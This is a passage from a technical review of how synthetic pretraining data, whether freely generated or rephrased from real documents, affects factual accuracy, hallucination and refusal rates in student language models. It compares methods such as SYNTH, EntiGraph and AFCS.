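Correcting claims is riskier than deleting them when the source is unreliable. Suppose the teacher gives Varnholt's date as 1847 in some documents and 1874 in others, and the checker relies on the faulty guide, which says 1874. Deleting the contradicted claims would remove the true date, but correcting them would change every 1847 to 1874, so the error would appear in every document about the town that the student trains on.

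### Accurate text can still teach guessing

In the trial by Becker and colleagues, students trained on text checked against Wikipedia still attempted at least 486 of the 500 biographies. The researchers also asked questions about invented concepts, which a student should decline to answer. FLAME's student refused 44% of these questions. When its training text was checked against Wikipedia, the rate rose to 51%, but with the longer drafts it fell to 39%. The student trained only on claims it knew refused 66%, although more of its refusals were to questions that did have answers.

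Becker and colleagues ran a further experiment to separate the effect of unfamiliar claims from that of the refusals in the training set. They built three sets with the same questions, each with 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals, and varied only how many of the factual claims in the answers the student had already learned.

| Claims the student knew | Biographies refused, of 500 | Share of claims supported |
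|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

All three students were trained on 302 examples of refusing, but only the one whose other training answers stayed within its knowledge learned to refuse often. Removing half of the unfamiliar claims would therefore probably do little to stop induced guessing. In a separate comparison with the same filter, cutting the refusals in the training set from 302 to 100 reduced the number of biographies the student refused from 252 to 66.

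*It's All Training* took a more direct approach by making a refusal, a correction or a hedge the right response to 20% of the training questions. Its largest student declined to describe 67% of subjects that were not in its training articles, while a model with a similar number of active parameters trained on web text declined 7%. The second model had probably been trained on text about many more of those subjects, so the refusals in the training set can't explain all of the difference.

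A filter based on what the student has already learned also limits what it can learn. If the student has never learned when Varnholt was founded, the filter will delete the correct date from the training text just as it would a false one. The developer would then need to supply the date another way, such as giving the student the charter when someone asks about the founding. A different student may have already learned the date, so the developer would have to repeat the test for each new model.

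## Comparisons of rewriting real documents with free generation

Filters work on text the teacher has already written, but a developer can also act earlier by giving the teacher a real document to work from, called a seed document. A teacher given Varnholt's charter only has to copy 1847 correctly. How much this helps depends on how closely the new text follows the document and whether the document is correct.

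### From textbooks written from memory to rephrased web pages

A developer who wants training text about Varnholt could instruct the teacher in several ways:

| Method | Instruction to the teacher | Where a falsehood can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Free generation | Write a textbook chapter on market towns | Every name and date comes from the teacher's memory |
| Text inspired by a document | Read the charter, then write something related, such as a history of the town's trade | The teacher fills in whatever the charter leaves out |
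| Grounded rephrasing | Restate the charter in plain modern English | The teacher misreads the charter or adds a detail, or the charter itself is wrong |

The best-known early collections were closer to free generation than to rewriting. According to *It's All Training*, Microsoft's Phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 2023, learned mainly from synthetic textbooks and matched the scores of much larger models. Cosmopedia openly reproduced the method a year later. Both relied on one kind of text, which made their documents too similar, and later Phi models brought back selected web pages.

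In WRAP (2024), a model rewrote web passages in four styles. For its Nemotron-CC dataset, NVIDIA used five kinds of prompt on pieces of Common Crawl pages, including prompts for lists of facts and for questions and answers. EntiGraph falls between these methods and free generation. A model lists the people, places and ideas in a document and then discusses how pairs and triples of them are related (Yang, *Continually Self-Improving AI*, 2026).

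Rephrasing has since become common. *It's All Training* names Kimi K2 and Nemotron 3 among the major models that use some form of it, and *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) introduces a rephrased collection of 486 billion tokens.

### An audit of inspired text

In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied new text inspired by real documents, rather than rewrites of them. They found pairs of related web documents, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write one of each pair from the other, and then used it to write new documents from real ones. Nothing required the model to keep to the facts. One real document was a post about coffee houses in San Diego, in which the writer complained that the baristas at Café Lestat could not make a good espresso. A synthetic version described the café as a stand-out with amazing baristas,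 and added a claim that the city had just under 100 coffee shops, almost half of them on one avenue.

The researchers sampled 10,000 documents from each source and had a language model look for factual errors. The last column below leaves out documents without checkable facts, such as diaries and opinion pieces.

| Source | No checkable facts | No error found | Factual error | Error rate among checkable documents |
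|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real web documents | 31.44% | 66.74% | 1.81% | 2.6% |
| Generator with 10 billion tokens of real text | 34.43% | 50.47% | 15.09% | 23.0% |
| Generator with 50 billion tokens of real text | 31.91% | 59.43% | 8.65% | 12.7% |

The judge's instructions contained only the document and no reference to check it against, so it would tend to miss errors on subjects its training covered poorly. It might also have labelled the invented coffee shops uncheckable. The rates count documents, not claims. If each checkable document made ten independent claims, an error rate of 23% would require only about 2.6% of the claims to be false.

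A larger supply of real text seems to have made the generator more accurate, but that generator also had five times as much training in total, counting repeats. About 8% of its documents were unrelated to their source documents, compared with 26% for the other generator. Both were small models that contained far less knowledge than the teachers most developers use, so a leading model would probably make fewer errors.

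Students still gained from this text. In the smaller experiment, a student whose training tokens were 37.5% synthetic answered 25.9% of TriviaQA's general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 22.5% for one trained on repeated real documents. As in the planting experiments, though, a benchmark like this one could easily miss false claims that the student learned.

### A document in view is no guarantee

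Teachers can add unsupported claims even when given the source document. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) tested this on 1,000 web documents with a 1-billion-parameter model. Without special training, 57.0% of the model's answers were unfaithful to the document, though some of those may still have been true. The paper's remedy is to reward the generator for faithfulness during training. With that reward, 76% of outputs had a recall above 80%, compared with 62% without special training. Recall that high presumably means that an output kept most of the source's content.

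GPT-4 did much better with EntiGraph, even though EntiGraph prompts it to go beyond the document. Yang and his co-authors, who designed the method, labelled 150 randomly chosen sentences themselves. Just over half were subjective, and the source supported 94.4% of the rest. That is about four unsupported sentences out of roughly 70, so the true rate of support could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 99%. The other study counted answers rather than sentences, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but a stronger generator is probably the main reason for the gap.

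Developers like small generators because they are cheap to run. *BeyondWeb*, a 2025 study of rephrased web text by the company DatologyAI, found little extra benefit from rephrasers with more than about 3 billion parameters, as *It's All Training* reports. Faithfulness may keep improving beyond that size. If so, a developer who picks the smallest generator with good benchmark results unknowingly gets more invented claims in the training data than a larger model would produce.

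### Training on nothing but Wikipedia-based text

SYNTH, the collection that *It's All Training* introduces, is an attempt to control what a student learns by tying all its factual training to chosen articles. The sources are 58,698 Wikipedia articles: 50,000 that Wikipedia's editors rank as the most important, and 8,698 on law, medicine and chemistry. The main part of the collection takes five steps:

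1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro writes examples of suitable questions, reasoning and answers.
2. The developers fine-tune two smaller models on these examples, one to ask questions and one to answer them.
3. The first model writes about 100 questions for each passage, with random settings for the type of question, its difficulty, the imagined user and the language.
4. The second model receives a question, the passage behind it and the most similar other passage. It writes out its reasoning and an answer.
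5. The developers train students from scratch on the results.

About 80 million tokens of source text become nearly 80 billion tokens of training text, which also includes arithmetic, editing and creative writing. The student models get no other pretraining and no fine-tuning.

To discourage induced guessing, SYNTH includes questions that call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge. Of all its questions, 10% are negative, 5% are absurd and 5% are ambiguous. The other 80% have ordinary answers.

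SYNTH uses every section of the 10,000 most important articles but only the introductions of the other 40,000 on the editors' list. If Varnholt had an article in the second group that gave its founding date only in a history section, the student's training data would not include the date.

### Testing the claims for SYNTH

*It's All Training* also measured factual precision from its comparison of models' claims with 500 Wikipedia articles. Precision here is the share of supported claims among those the article either supports or contradicts.

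| Model | Supported | Contradicted | Undecided | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 31.1% | 16.3% | 52.6% | 65.7% |
| SYNTH student, 0.6 billion | 42.1% | 11.0% | 47.0% | 79.3% |
| SYNTH student, 13 billion | 46.0% | 10.3% | 43.6% | 81.7% |
| OLMoE, 7 billion | 33.1% | 7.0% | 59.9% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-MoE, 16 billion | 36.9% | 7.6% | 55.5% | 82.9% |

The small SYNTH student beat a Qwen model of the same size that had trained on more than 200 times as many tokens. But all 500 subjects in the test came from SYNTH's own source articles, so it mainly measures how well the students retained their training material. The other models' training covered far more subjects.

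The paper also states that SYNTH's students have the highest precision in every size group, but its figures contradict this. OLMoE and DeepSeek-MoE, both trained on web text, score slightly higher than the largest SYNTH student. All three models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. The differences are within the margins of error, so a tie is the fairest reading. The SYNTH student had the largest share of supported claims, but it also had a larger share of contradicted claims than the other two (10.3% against 7.0% and 7.6%). Precision does not show this because it ignores undecided claims.

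Another test used 600 subjects with good Wikipedia articles that were not among SYNTH's sources. The claim counts in the table cover only the descriptions that a model attempted.

| | Largest SYNTH student | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer, subjects in SYNTH's sources | 20% | 1% |
| Declined to answer, other subjects | 67% | 7% |
| Precision when answering, subjects in SYNTH's sources | 82% | 83% |
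| Precision when answering, other subjects | 62% | 81% |
| Supported claims, other subjects | 960 | 10,581 |
| Contradicted claims, other subjects | 596 | 2,459 |

Because it declined so often, the SYNTH student made 76% fewer contradicted claims than OLMoE, though it also made 91% fewer supported ones. When it did answer, it was much less reliable than on subjects it had studied. The names of 302 of the subjects never appeared in SYNTH, but the student still described about a quarter of these, with a precision of 55%. Induced guessing had become rarer but hadn't gone away. The paper doesn't include a student trained without the refusals, corrections and hedges, so it is unclear how much they contributed to the reduction.

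*It's All Training* offers less evidence for its criticism of rival methods. It argues that EntiGraph can introduce claims that the source doesn't contain, that Active Reading lacks a step for verifying facts, and that in both cases the teacher's hallucinations pass to the student. It cites two earlier papers for this but includes no experiment that trains a student on either method's text. Its description of SYNTH also includes no step that compares the finished answers with the passages, so SYNTH's teacher could also have added claims that the passages don't contain. Yang counted EntiGraph's unsupported sentences, but *It's All Training* gives no such count for SYNTH.

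### What a faithful rewrite leaves out

A summary that calls Varnholt a market town with an old charter is faithful but omits the founding date. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AFCS*, measured how often rewriting causes such omissions. They rewrote about 6.7 million English Wikipedia articles with the prompts from WRAP and Nemotron-CC and with their own method, AFCS. This method first extracts single facts from an article, using separate prompts for tables, lists, numbers and ordinary prose. It then checks each fact against the source and has a model write summaries, questions or other short texts that must state that fact.

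A judge model checked whether the new text still stated each fact exactly, so a full date shortened to a year counted as lost. WRAP's prompts kept 73.0% of the facts, Nemotron-CC's 77.0% and AFCS 85.1%. The reference facts have the same format as the ones AFCS extracts. If AFCS's own extractor produced them, the test leaves out any facts the extractor missed, which favors AFCS.

Wang and colleagues examined 200 lost facts and concluded that rewriting tends to drop minor people and places, entries in lists and tables, and exact dates. Their measurements only weakly support this. WRAP kept between 72.5% and 73.4% of each of these three kinds of fact, about the same as its overall rate, and Nemotron-CC kept slightly more of them than of facts in general. The number of facts in an article mattered far more than their kind. In articles with at least 100 facts, WRAP kept 61.2%, Nemotron-CC 66.5%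 and AFCS 82.5%. Most of the loss seems to occur because a teacher rewriting an article with many facts has to select which to keep.

To see what students learned, the researchers continued training a 7-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens of each kind of text. They tested it on PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, and grouped the results by how often people look up each question's subject on Wikipedia.

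| Page views per month | Before this training | WRAP | Nemotron-CC | AFCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | 25.1% | 32.5% | 32.5% | 38.2% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 11.6% | 14.7% | 14.7% | 20.6% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 19.6% | 22.0% | 23.7% | 26.1% |
| Over 10,000 | 50.6% | 48.7% | 51.1% | 49.9% |

AFCS helped most with obscure subjects and not at all with the most popular ones, which had presumably appeared many times in the model's earlier training data. The pattern was nearly the same for a 32-billion-parameter model. Rewriting by itself added little. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 25.2% overall after training on the original Wikipedia text, 25.7% with WRAP, 26.4% with Nemotron-CC and 29.8% with AFCS.

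Wang and colleagues tested the effect of omitting facts. They trained one student on questions and answers about all the extracted facts and another on questions and answers about half of them, with the same total amount of training. The first scored 27.0% on PopQA and the second 24.8%. The model had started at 23.1%, so leaving out half of the facts removed more than half of the gain. Repetition also mattered, since a student that saw all the facts but only one question about each scored 25.7%.

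A student doesn't necessarily learn the facts stated in its training text. SimpleQA Verified is a set of 1,000 hard factual questions. The Wikipedia articles contained the answers to 55.5% of them, but the 7-billion-parameter AFCS student answered 6.2% of them correctly.

### Comparisons that hold the generator fixed

The fairest test of grounding would have the same teacher rewrite real documents and generate text freely, since a stronger teacher writes more accurately whatever its instructions. Several studies come close to this design, but most of them don't measure factual accuracy.

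*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compares rewriting with free generation. In the rewritten training text, a model has turned Common Crawl pages into Wikipedia-like prose or questions and answers. The freely generated text is in the style of a textbook. The paper studies scaling laws, which describe how a model's predictions improve with its size and training data, but a model can get better at predicting text without becoming more truthful.

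*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* is one of the more careful studies of rephrasing because it varies the prompt, the generator and the source documents separately. It evaluates each combination by training a new model on 21 billion tokens and averaging that model's scores for factual knowledge, reading and reasoning. A prompt that made the teacher invent more facts could therefore still get the highest average if it raised the reading and reasoning scores enough. The same reservation applies to *BeyondWeb*, which Yang and colleagues cite for the finding that synthetic text can be up to seven times as effective for training as real text.

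Yang compared EntiGraph with plain rephrasing, using GPT-4 for both to generate training text from 265 articles and short books. The student, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, then answered multiple-choice questions about these sources without access to them. Its accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2% after training on 455 million tokens from EntiGraph. Rephrasing improved accuracy much more slowly, and Yang stopped at 38 million tokens. EntiGraph, the looser method, also did better when both sets of text were written by Llama 3.1 8B, a model about as capable as the student, so GPT-4's extra knowledge can't be the whole explanation. EntiGraph connects each fact with many others, whereas repeated paraphrases of the same page add little new.

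In the tests by Wang and colleagues, though, a version of EntiGraph raised the PopQA score only from 23.1% to 23.5%. They trained on about 3,000 tokens per Wikipedia article, while Yang generated about 1.7 million for each article or book. EntiGraph works by exploring connections between entities, which probably takes far more than 3,000 tokens.

Yang also counted false claims, which few of these studies do. After further training to follow instructions, both students summarised the articles from memory, and GPT-4 checked each claim against the original. When asked for longer summaries, the EntiGraph student added important points and only a few more false claims, while a student trained on the articles themselves added mostly false claims. This is good evidence that a model learns more from varied grounded text than from repeated training on a few pages, but neither student was trained on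 freely generated text.

The accuracy scores in *AFCS* don't show whether a student learned more falsehoods, because they treat a wrong answer and a refusal alike. When Wang and colleagues left out the step that checks extracted facts against the source, accuracy on PopQA fell only from 29.80% to 29.77%. Perhaps the extractor made few mistakes for the check to catch, since 94.1% of its facts were correct in a sample of 500 articles. But a student that had learned extra falsehoods would also have scored the same if they affected only questions it would have failed anyway.

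*It's All Training* compares matched 600-million-parameter students and finds that the one trained on SYNTH beat the one trained on the original text of Wikipedia by 14 points on open questions. It reports no factual precision for the Wikipedia student. The biography trial in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* measured hallucination, but it compared Wikipedia with text that the models wrote from memory and involved no rephrasing.

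None of these experiments has one teacher write about the same subjects both with the articles and from memory, then compares how many false claims the students trained on each set make. I predict from the other evidence that training on the text written with the articles would lead to far fewer false claims about obscure subjects, because models often guess about them.

### When the document is wrong

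Faithful rephrasing copies the source's errors along with its facts. As a simple model, let s be the share of claims in the document that are false, and u the share of its true claims that the teacher turns into false ones. Then

false share after rephrasing = s + (1 − s)u.

If s is 2% and u is 5%, about 6.9% of the rephrased claims are false. A teacher writing from memory might get 60% of the founding dates of small towns wrong but only 1% of the capitals of countries. Rephrasing a document would then greatly reduce the errors about towns but increase the errors about capitals. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the teacher never corrects errors in the source.

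Grounding also changes how errors repeat. A teacher working from memory may give the same wrong date, 1874, in every document it writes about the town of Varnholt. If it rephrases ten independent sources instead, and only one has the wrong date, the other nine documents will contradict it. This protection disappears when all the text about a subject comes from a single article. SYNTH has about 100 questions per passage, so one wrong date in an introduction could reach the student dozens of times with nothing to contradict it. Wang and colleagues check their extracted facts against Wikipedia, but they don't check whether Wikipedia itself is correct.

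The web contains more errors than Wikipedia does, and rephrasing can make them harder for a student model to discount. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* includes a prompt for clear, well-structured English in the style of Wikipedia. Li and colleagues found that models give more weight to formal sources and to correctly spelled text. The misspellings in a forum post that dates Varnholt to 1874 are a sign that the post may be unreliable, but a rewrite in encyclopedic prose removes them and keeps the date. A developer could avoid this by telling the teacher model to name the kind of source in the new text, or by comparing several documents about a subject before rephrasing them.
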